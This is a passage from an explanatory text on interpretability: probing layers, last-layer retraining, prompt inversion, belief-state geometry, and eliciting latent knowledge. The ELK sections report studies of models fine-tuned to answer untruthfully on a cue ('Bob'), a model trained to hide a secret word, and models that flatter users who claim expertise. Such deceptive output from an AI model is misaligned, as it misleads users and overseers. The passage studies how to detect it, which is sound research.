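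In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey. The table gives each network's accuracy on the group of images where it did worst.

| Training images | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
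| background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without mismatched backgrounds recognised the birds almost as well as one trained on birds alone. Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced the final linear layer with a new one, fitted on a small set with equal numbers of images from each combination of bird and background, and kept all other weights fixed. This is the same procedure as training a probe. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. In a task about hair colour, where blond men made up 1% of the data, accuracy on the worst group rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The vector already contained the information about birds and hair, but the old final layer gave it too little weight.

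These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and could have learned to recognise birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained other networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half something harder, such as a coat or a dress. When both halves always agreed with the label during training, the networks relied entirely on the digit and got 0% on images where the halves disagreed. A linear classifier on the last-layer vectors could still tell coats from dresses with high accuracy. It was much less accurate when the bottom half showed photographs of cars and trucks, unless the halves disagreed in a few training images. Alain and Bengio had shown with an untrained network that random layers can preserve some of this information, so Kirichenko and colleagues ran a further comparison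 to confirm that their networks had learned something about the harder half.

Retraining the final layer has limits. An ImageNet classifier tends to rely on texture, whereas people rely on shape. On images whose shape and texture conflicted, a new final layer raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21% to 34%, but a network trained entirely on images without useful texture reached 81%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst, but that the retrained classifier remains susceptible to misleading correlations.

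The neglected features in these experiments, such as a coat in the bottom half, all help to predict the label, even if the network doesn't use them. The results therefore show that the last layer keeps more task-relevant information than the network uses, in a form that a linear reader can extract, but not that it keeps information unrelated to the task.

### Are middle layers better summaries of a text?

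Programs that search or sort texts often represent each text as a single vector, called a text embedding, and compare these vectors. Developers have usually taken the vectors from a model's last layer, but an earlier layer may work better if the last one specialises in predicting the next token.

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared every layer of several models on 32 tasks, which involved classifying texts, grouping similar ones and ranking search results. The models included the transformers Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT, as well as Mamba. In nearly every task an intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle.

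To explain this, they measured how widely a text's token vectors spread out. The vectors of $N$ tokens form the rows of a matrix $Z$, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^\top$ is divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues to give its share. The main measure is the entropy $S$ of these shares, calculated like the entropy of a prediction but with natural logarithms. If four tokens have identical vectors, one eigenvalue has the entire share and $S=0$. If the four vectors have the same length and are at right angles, $S=\log 4$. So $e^S$ is roughly the number of directions in use, which is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second.

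In Pythia, this entropy fell sharply in the middle layers and rose again towards the output. Skean and colleagues interpret the dip as the model filtering out detail and keeping what matters. They also measured curvature (how sharply the path through successive tokens' vectors turns) and several kinds of stability, such as whether a text's vector stays similar when a few characters change. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, all these measures correlated strongly with the scores on the tasks. This correlation doesn't prove that compression makes the middle layers useful.

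By this measure the last layer is less compressed than the middle. It can still have discarded the most information, because each token's final vector has to point towards a different prediction, which should spread the vectors apart again. Lombardo and colleagues measured the spread across text from six sources, instead of within single prompts, and found that it narrows in the last phase, when layers add long vectors along few directions. These additions can outweigh differences in topic in any comparison based on distances, even if a probe could still find the topic.

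Newer results suggest that the middle layers have a smaller advantage. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained linear probes on nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, using 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. Reading the residual stream at 60% of the depth instead of at the end changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 percentage points, with an average gain of about half a point. Reading the normalised vector entering the feed-forward block at the same depth gained 2.0 to 3.5 points. Normalisation adds no information to a vector, so most of this gain must come from a format that is easier for the probes to read. Normalisation may have helped because the researchers averaged the vectors of all tokens in a text, and a few very long vectors could otherwise have dominated the average.

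Other studies place the best layer later than the middle:

- In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), scores for classification, search and text similarity rose, dipped at intermediate depths and recovered near the top. The best scores usually came from the last few layers, though not always from the very last.
- *ReverseEOL* (2026) reports that the last layer did worse in every setting tested, while the layer just before it was the best or close to it. One of the methods it tested asks the model to sum up a sentence in one word, so the next token is itself a summary, which may favour late layers.
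- In *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026), the best layer depended on the task. With Qwen3, for example, putting search results in order worked best with much earlier layers than finding the results did.

The studies agree that the very last layer is seldom the best choice, but not on how far back to go.

The training objective matters more than depth itself. Skean and colleagues found that in four kinds of image transformer, accuracy at recognising objects rose all the way to the last layer. In a fifth kind, which learns by predicting the next patch of an image, accuracy peaked in the middle, as in language models. Odonnat and colleagues later found that earlier layers can help in other image models too, especially when the test images differ a lot from the training images. When they probed an image model on unfamiliar kinds of images, intermediate layers did best. After they trained the model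 further on those kinds of images, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layers.

Late layers are "task-relevant" in the sense that they make the information for the training task easiest to read. Intermediate layers often work better for other tasks, which makes them more "generic". A lower score at the last layer shows that simple methods extract less information from it, but the information may still be there.

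### Recovering the prompt

It would be hard to argue that the last layers discard everything irrelevant if someone could reconstruct the entire prompt from them. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never lead to the same final vector, even if we look only at the last token position. The proof has three steps:

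1. Fix two prompts and consider the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the model's weights. For the usual smooth components, this function is real-analytic, which means that it equals a convergent power series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume.
2. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can choose weights that separate the two prompts. For example, an attention head can copy the first token that differs into the last position. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore give the two prompts different vectors with probability 1.
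3. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it can't squeeze a region with volume into a set without any. Training therefore doesn't create collisions either.

Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six models and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two vectors was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 after the last layer. Vectors also tend to get longer in later layers, so the growing distances don't necessarily mean that those layers separate prompts better.

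The theorem treats the numbers in a vector as exact, but computers round them. The final vector of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. If each takes 16 bits, the vector has 65,536 bits. Choosing one of the model's roughly 128,000 tokens takes about 17 bits, so a prompt of 4,000 tokens needs about 68,000. There are therefore more possible prompts of that length than possible vectors, and some prompts must share a vector. This means a single vector can't preserve every long prompt exactly, although two prompts that share one would be nearly impossible to find by chance.

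SIPIT, the algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues built to recover prompts, needs the vectors at every position of one layer. It recovers the tokens from left to right. Once it has the first $t-1$ tokens, it tries vocabulary tokens in position $t$, running the model on each, until one reproduces the observed vector. It uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues don't give an efficient method for recovering the prompt from the last position's vector alone, and leave it to future work.

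Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, did the same for GPT-2's last layer with a different search. For each position, they adjusted an artificial input vector until the model produced the observed last-layer vector, then tested the real tokens nearest to that input vector. With up to 10,000 candidates per position, they recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts exactly. They recovered content words almost perfectly, and most errors involved common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours.

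The last-layer vector at a position is used to predict the next token, but it evidently keeps a trace of the current one. The trace can be small, because once the earlier tokens are known, the vector only has to single out one of about 50,000 candidates, which takes 16 bits. The searches also had full access to the model's weights and ran the model many times per token. They show that generic information about the input can be recovered in principle, though a linear probe may not be able to read it.

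The same distinction applies to the output. If $z$ is the normalised final vector and $u_i$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $i$, then the probabilities satisfy

$$\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (u_i-u_j)\cdot z.$$

One can solve for $z$ given as many suitable ratios as $z$ has numbers. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses this fact to recover a model's final vector from its output probabilities, up to a linear transformation. The normalised final vector therefore can't hold anything besides the coming output, if that means the complete list of probabilities. It does hold much more than the token that the model picks, although much of this extra information may show up only in tiny differences between the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

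### Beliefs about later tokens

A good way to test what the final layer keeps is to look for information about tokens further ahead, which matters for the text as a whole but not always for the next token. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied this information in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using artificial data for which they could calculate exactly what an ideal predictor should believe.

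They generated the data with hidden Markov models. Such a process moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the current state, but can assign a probability to each one. This list of probabilities, $\eta$, is the belief state. If $T^{(x)}$ is the table of probabilities for emitting token $x$ while moving from one state to another, the observer updates the belief after seeing $x$ to

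$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

One of their examples is a process that repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit. Suppose an observer sees two tokens in a row without knowing which of the three steps the first came from.

| Tokens seen | Belief about the next step | Next token is 1 | Token after that is 1 |
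|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | certainly the random bit | 50% | 0% |
| 1, 0 | "0" or "1", equally likely | 50% | 75% |

The two beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after it. To predict later tokens well, a network must represent the two beliefs differently somewhere, but not necessarily in its final vector.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two other processes and used linear regression to map the models' vectors to the correct belief states. The first process, Mess3, has three hidden states. A belief about three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. The regression found this fractal in a two-dimensional slice of the final layer's 64-dimensional vectors. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, and it disappeared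 when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

The second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. The regression failed on each layer alone, including the final one. It succeeded only when the researchers joined the vectors of all layers into one, which also gave it more numbers to work with. Distances between the recovered belief states matched the true distances closely ($R^2=0.95$) but matched differences in next-token predictions much less well ($R^2=0.31$), so the layers together represented more than the next token.

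In Mess3, different beliefs lead to different next-token predictions, so predicting the next token requires the final layer to distinguish them. The Mess3 result therefore doesn't prove that the final layer keeps information beyond that. The process with 36 belief states is the more informative test, and there the final layer had no linear map of the distinctions that next-token prediction doesn't require. Both results fit the description of late layers as "task-relevant", if the term refers to information that can be read out linearly.

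The evidence comes from tiny models with vocabularies of two or three tokens, and Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the models use the belief states. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) adds that attention can't carry out the ideal belief update exactly as written, which changes the shapes that appear inside the model. Natural language has far more possible hidden states than a model has dimensions, so a model could represent them only in compressed form.

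The failed regression is consistent with the theorem about recovering prompts. The tokens seen so far determine the belief state. If every prompt has its own final vector, someone could in principle work out the prompt from that vector and then calculate the belief state with the formula above, even where no linear map recovers it. Shai and colleagues expect that a model trained to predict several tokens at once would need the same belief states but distribute them differently across its layers.

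## Can a model hold a right answer that its last layers do not deliver?

A model that answers a question wrongly may still have the right answer in one of its layers. Researchers call that answer hidden knowledge if they can recover it. To find it, they need questions whose answers they already know and a reason to think that a recovered answer came from the model, not from the method used to read it out.

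### Overthinking

If the solved examples in a prompt have wrong labels, a language model tends to give the next item a wrong label too. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied where in the network this happens. They gave 11 models prompts with up to 40 solved examples from 14 text classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of financial news. They compared prompts with correct labels to prompts in which they had swapped the labels consistently, so that every example of one class carried the name of another.

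Halawi and colleagues then applied the logit lens to each layer and checked how often the true label ranked above the others, after correcting for the model's general preference for certain labels. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with right and wrong examples. The two accuracies separated at nearly the same depth on almost every task (in GPT-J, between layers 13 and 14). After that point, accuracy kept rising with right examples but fell with wrong ones. They call this overthinking, because the model would do better if it stopped early. To measure the effect, they set everything the later layers add to zero.

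| Model | Last layer kept | Wrong examples, full model | Wrong examples, stopped early | Right examples, full model | Right examples, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 30 of 48 | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 16 of 28 | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 of 44 | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's gain is clearly larger than chance. Llama 2 7B, which isn't in the table, did better at layer 19 than at its last layer on all 14 tasks.

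Late attention heads cause most of the loss in accuracy. Removing only these heads from GPT-J raised its accuracy to 47.6%, while removing only the late feed-forward blocks raised it to 38.0%. Some of the heads copy labels from similar examples earlier in the prompt. When the researchers removed five such heads, about 1% of the total, the accuracy gap between right and wrong examples shrank by 39% on average, and accuracy with right examples hardly changed.

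GPT-J's middle layers don't fully preserve the right answers, though. At layer 16, the model already does 16 points worse with wrong examples than with right ones. When the late layers replace a true answer with a copied wrong label, they are doing what training rewards, since a text that has mislabelled 40 items will probably mislabel the next.

### A letter count that goes missing

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to complete sentences such as "The number of 'p's in 'apple' is". The models had to answer in a single forward pass. The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered 1, whatever the word.

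Linear probes did much better. At the last token of the word, they recovered the count with over 80% accuracy in most layers, even when the model went on to answer wrongly. At the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, their accuracy stayed below 80%, so some of the information doesn't reach that token.

To see what happens to the rest, the researchers applied the logit lens to prompts that the model got wrong. They measured how far the probability of the model's wrong answer exceeded that of the correct count. This gap widened in the last two layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last feed-forward block added about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention heads added 9, and its feed-forward block added 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, almost all of the widening (7.5 points) came from the last feed-forward block. Larger and instruction-tuned versions showed the same pattern.

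Datta and colleagues conclude that these late components suppress a correct count, much as suppression neurons lower the scores of particular tokens. But the measurement doesn't prove that the correct count was ever ahead. The gap has to be positive at the end on prompts that the model gets wrong, so if the lens gives all digits a low probability in earlier layers, the gap must widen late, whatever the cause. Patching gives some causal support for suppression. The researchers copied one late attention head's output from a run on the original prompt into a run with a different word or letter. This moved the model away from the original prompt's correct count, by 10–15% of the difference between the two runs.

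The probes also had an easier task than the model. The researchers trained a separate probe for each letter, so the probe for "p" never had to work out from the prompt which letter to count. That probe may also have added up information about individual letters that the model never adds up. Testing on new words rules out memorisation, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the probe did the adding. The experiment therefore shows that the models hold the information needed for the count, but not that they have counted.

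### Models that err on cue

Anyone could check the answers in these experiments. In a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the harder problem of extracting a model's knowledge when nobody can check the answer and the model's output may be misleading. They called it eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

People can train a probe only on questions they can answer. On those questions, the true answer is also the answer people would give, so the training examples don't determine which of the two the probe will follow. The two differ only on questions that people get wrong, and people have no correct labels for those.

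*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tests this by fine-tuning eight models separately on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model accepts 41 + 28 = 69 for Alice, but for Bob it accepts 79, where the first digit is one too high.

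The researchers trained linear probes to predict the correct answers using only Alice's prompts, then tested them on Bob's. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. In the middle layers, the probes usually still indicated the correct answer on Bob's prompts, even though the model's output was wrong. In later layers the results were less predictable, and some probes matched Bob's wrong answers.

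To summarise the results, Mallen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour a probe recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The floor is the AUROC of a last-layer probe that has learned Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of one that has learned the correct answers on Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In the version closest to ELK, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, and the best method reached 0.79, about three-quarters of the gap. A related method flagged Bob's prompts (AUROC 0.95) without examples of wrong answers, by checking whether the probe scores from all layers formed an unusual pattern.

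The last layer still held the truth while the model was giving the wrong answer. A probe trained on Bob's own prompts, with the correct answers as labels, reached 0.862 there, against 0.867 on Alice's prompts. But a probe trained on Alice's prompts could no longer reliably find the truth on Bob's. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes the same problem. A probe that learns only from prompts instructing the model to give the true answer can't distinguish the truth from the instructed answer. Such a probe can fail on other prompts even though the truth is still there. A probe trained on a mixture of prompts recovered it perfectly from the same vectors.

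However, the correct answer has no special status in these models. Probes trained to detect Bob's wrong answers on Bob's prompts also worked on Alice's prompts, where the model answers correctly. The models seem to compute both answers every time, perhaps because fine-tuning required both. A model that had learned only the wrong answer might have no correct answer to recover.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, tested a different kind of concealment by training a model to describe a secret word without ever stating it. The word appeared in neither the training texts nor the prompt, but both the logit lens and sparse autoencoders could recover it.

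### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find the truth without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

1. Answer each yes-no question both ways, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and store the model's vector for each version.
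2. Subtract the average "Yes" vector from all the "Yes" vectors and the average "No" vector from all the "No" vectors. Otherwise the probe could simply detect the last word.
3. Use a linear probe to turn the two vectors into probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true.
4. Adjust the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+,\,p^-)^2.$$

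The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gives 0.5 would also make it zero, so the second term penalises this. For $p^+=0.9$ and $p^-=0.2$, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which of the two groups of answers is true, so Burns and colleagues chose the assignment that gave the higher accuracy.

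On ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompts, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS stayed accurate when it read the encoder, the part of UnifiedQA that processes the question (82.1% before and 83.8% after), but its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% when it read the decoder, which writes the answer. This fits the pattern in the quirky models, where later layers are more likely to follow the output. But putting correctly answered questions at the start had a similar effect, so the model may have been reacting to an unusual prompt rather than to the false answers.

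Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that features unrelated to truth can satisfy the loss equally well. Take any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, and let $h$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$. The loss is then

$$\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2+\min(h,\,1-h)^2 = 0,$$

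which is the best possible value. The proof shows that such solutions exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them.

Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS on telling positive from negative film reviews, using layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and in many runs CCS separated the two words perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what Alice, an expert, thought of the review. CCS then separated the prompts by Alice's opinion rather than by whether the review was positive.

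A person's opinions are also consistent under negation, so this consistency can't distinguish the model's knowledge from the beliefs of someone in the text. Adding more rules of logic wouldn't help if that person reasons logically. Results from the quirky models partly support CCS, which rarely switched to Bob's errors. But it recovered only 54% of the gap after training on Alice's easy questions and 15% after training on all questions, even though its main advantage was supposed to be that it could use questions nobody can label.

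### Answers that never come out

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave hidden knowledge a precise definition. Suppose a question has several right answers $a$ and several plausible wrong answers $\tilde a$, and a method $S$ gives each answer a score. The model's knowledge according to that method is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(a) > S(\tilde a)}{\text{number of pairs}}.$$

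An external method can use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal method can also use the vectors inside the model. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal method gives a clearly higher $K$ than every external one.

One of the questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. In the published example, Gemma 2 9B has two right and four wrong answers to rank, which gives eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

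| Scoring method | Highest-scoring answer | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| probability of writing the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
| probability of judging the answer correct when asked | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5 of 8 |
| linear probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

In 1,000 attempts, the model never once wrote "Volvo Buses".

The full study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it was missing. On average, $K$ was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external method. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts.

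This knowledge is hard to use. When the researchers used the probe to pick the best of the 1,000 samples, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have been 32.0% if the samples had always included the right answer.

For each model, the probe used the layer that worked best on a separate set of questions. The result therefore shows that the model's vectors contain information that its answers do not reflect, but not that the last layers lost that information.

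### Does the knowledge belong to the model or the probe?

A probe learns from labelled answers, so it may supply some of the knowledge itself. The probe in Gekhman and colleagues' study can't simply have memorised the facts, because they removed overlaps between the training and test questions. It also had to rank answers to the same question, so it couldn't succeed just by detecting whether the question was familiar to the model.

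The probe also cannot have learned only which answers the model finds likely. It could have learned this from its training examples, because the right ones were the model's first choices and the wrong ones were sampled with extra randomness. But a probe that favoured likely answers would have given a very low rank to an answer that the model never writes.

Another possible explanation is that the probe partly learned to prefer tidy, database-style names. The right examples in training exactly matched the spelling in a database, and the missing answers that the researchers added came from the same database, while all the wrong answers came from the model. Adding equally tidy wrong names to the list would test this explanation.

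*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) avoids the problem by not using a probe. It gives the model only the first token of the right answer, and the model has to write the rest. The control uses wrong first tokens that are equally likely and belong to the same type of answer.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) also relies on the models' behaviour. It asks ten questions about each of 2,150 facts and finds that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have stored 95–98% of them. The models store obscure facts nearly as reliably as popular ones, but recall the obscure ones much less reliably. On this view, a different prompt might bring out the knowledge that probes find.

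Training can also bring out the right answer. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning rewards a model for the right answers it occasionally gives, until it gives them reliably. This adds no new facts and works only if the right answer sometimes appears, so it would be of little help with an answer that is missing from 1,000 samples.

Truth probes may also respond to plausibility. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of what the model believes. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes checking whether a probe abstains on statements that are neither true nor false, or that the model can't have learned about. A probe that confidently labels such a statement as true is probably measuring something other than truth.

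### Do truth probes transfer to new tasks?

If a probe detects truth in general, it should also work on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether the model's own answer was correct. They trained a probe on each of seven question sets and tested it on the other six. Probes transferred between sets of general-knowledge questions, but mostly failed to transfer between these and biology or maths. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Training on six sets together didn't make a probe reliable on the seventh. Probes at 75% of the depth gave similar results, so the poor transfer isn't limited to the last layer.

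*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports better transfer with probes on layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B. The probes classified statements of five kinds as true or false, including definitions, logical inferences and facts about fictional worlds, and a probe trained on one kind worked well on the others. But the probes did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on cases where the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. They also failed when the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement broke the instruction. A probe trained on all these cases did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single kind of example does not find it.

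The two studies are compatible. A probe that has seen every domain may work by adding up a separate direction for each, which loses little accuracy if the directions are nearly at right angles. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up their separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on everything. Such a probe may not work in a domain it hasn't seen, which is where ELK would need it. Ying and colleagues also found that steering along the general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, whereas steering along domain-specific directions increased its confidence in correct answers. This suggests that the model may not use the general direction, even though a probe can decode it.

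How well a probe transfers also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on simple factual statements was almost perfect on them from layer 4. But on negated versions of those statements, it labeled nearly all the true ones false and the false ones true at layers 4 to 10. It handled both kinds of statement only in the middle layers. One explanation is that the early layers encode whether words such as "Paris" and "France" belong together, which adding "not" doesn't change.

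Better training data can help probes transfer. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on plain factual statements did better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, than probes trained on MMLU itself. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) removed some shortcuts a probe might exploit. It added "True" or "False" to each of a model's answers and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was accurate. Right and wrong answers came with each word equally often, so neither the style of an answer nor the added word alone could show whether the word was accurate.

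After training on one set of trivia questions, these probes reached AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on a second set and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third, across three small models. They worked best near the middle of the network. They beat ordinary probes in five of six comparisons, although part of the advantage may come from reading a different token. The training examples therefore probably explain some of the poor transfer in other studies, but an AUROC of 0.57 is barely better than guessing.

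### Knowledge with an answer key

GPT-J and the quirky models provide the best evidence that a right answer can fail to reach the output. In GPT-J, the late layers override part of an answer that is already readable. In the quirky models, the truth is still readable at the last layer, but the output doesn't reflect it.

People already knew everything that these methods recovered. The researchers could tell that these answers were right only because they had an answer key, such as the labels of news items, the number of letters in a word or a database of authors. Mallen and colleagues chose such questions deliberately, because they couldn't have measured success without knowing the truth. Their "hard" questions were the hardest quarter of each set, not questions beyond human experts.

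## What would count as knowledge that humans lack?

Nobody has an answer key for knowledge that is new to every human, so anyone looking for it needs to decide in advance what would count as finding it.

Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Beyond interpretability* (2022) that people need a language for learning from AI. Kim pictured the problem as two overlapping circles, M for what a machine represents and H for what humans represent. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* builds on this picture. The human concept of king safety in chess lies in the overlap, because researchers have found traces of it in chess networks. The rest of M, written M − H, contains what the machine represents and humans don't.

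Novel knowledge is only the part of M − H that is true and usable. For example, a network that reads X-rays might represent a scratch on one hospital's scanner. The scratch belongs to M − H until somebody notices it, but doctors would learn nothing about disease from it.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect that even the concepts that humans and machines seem to share would differ on closer inspection. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a single neuron whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text reasonably well. It is called the "sentiment neuron", but what it responds to may differ systematically from what people mean by sentiment. A concept with a familiar name could therefore still contain something new to humans.

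### Four kinds of new knowledge

Suppose a network learns from sound recordings of 20,000 beehives to predict whether a colony will die within a month. In one of the network's last layers, a sparse autoencoder finds a feature that nobody can name, and it is strongest in recordings of colonies that later die. The feature could be any of the following.

| Kind of knowledge | What the beekeepers might learn |
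|---|---|
| new fact | a colony is in danger when its hum drops below a certain pitch |
| new concept | hives sometimes make a pattern of pulses that nobody has described |
| new link between known concepts | two familiar signals, one from swarming and one from overheating, occur together before a colony dies |
| skill that can't be put into words | after hearing enough examples, beekeepers can pick out the doomed hives but can't explain how |

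Some kinds of knowledge are harder to get out of a network than others. A fact or a link can be stated in existing words, so a lens or a written description might reveal it. A lens can't show a new concept in this way, because there is no word for it. People may be able to learn a skill from the network only through examples.

### Four tests

Knowledge that humans lack has to be true of the world, used by the model, absent from the human record, and transferable to a person or another model. Each condition needs its own evidence.

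**True of the world.** Suppose that 40% of the colonies with the feature die, compared with 5% of the others. This could be luck. If the autoencoder has 16,384 features and the researchers test each at the 5% significance level, about 820 will seem related to colony death even if none is. Or the feature may detect the faint buzz of a microphone used by a beekeeper with many sick colonies, instead of anything about the bees. New recordings from other places, made with other microphones, would expose both problems. If the figures there are 38% and 6%, the feature does predict death. To find out whether the sound's cause also kills the bees, someone would have to change that cause and see whether more colonies survive.

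**Used by the model.** The researchers remove the feature's direction from the network's vectors. For the colonies that have the feature, the average predicted risk falls from 40% to 12%, while removing random directions of the same size hardly changes it. This test supports the claim that the network knew something. Without it, the feature might be a pattern that the autoencoder found in the recordings but the network didn't use.

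To test whether the knowledge is absent from the human record, the researchers search journals and old manuals. They check whether signs that beekeepers already use, such as temperature and the loss of a queen, predict when the feature is active, and they ask experienced beekeepers to sort the recordings. A single manual from 1890 that describes the sound would show that people had already discovered it, but no search can prove that such a manual doesn't exist. The test is especially hard for language models, because their training text is part of the human record and far too long for anyone to read.

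**Transferable.** *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that must be useful for some task and free of irrelevant information. Someone who knows what a beak is, for instance, can use that to recognise birds. This suggests testing learners before and after teaching them the concept through examples, with new examples in the second test. Any practice may help a little, so a second group should study examples chosen at random. Suppose beekeepers who study 40 recordings chosen using the feature improve from 50% to 71% at picking out doomed colonies, while those who study 40 random recordings reach 53%. Then people have learned the knowledge. If only another network can learn it, it is usable but remains outside H.

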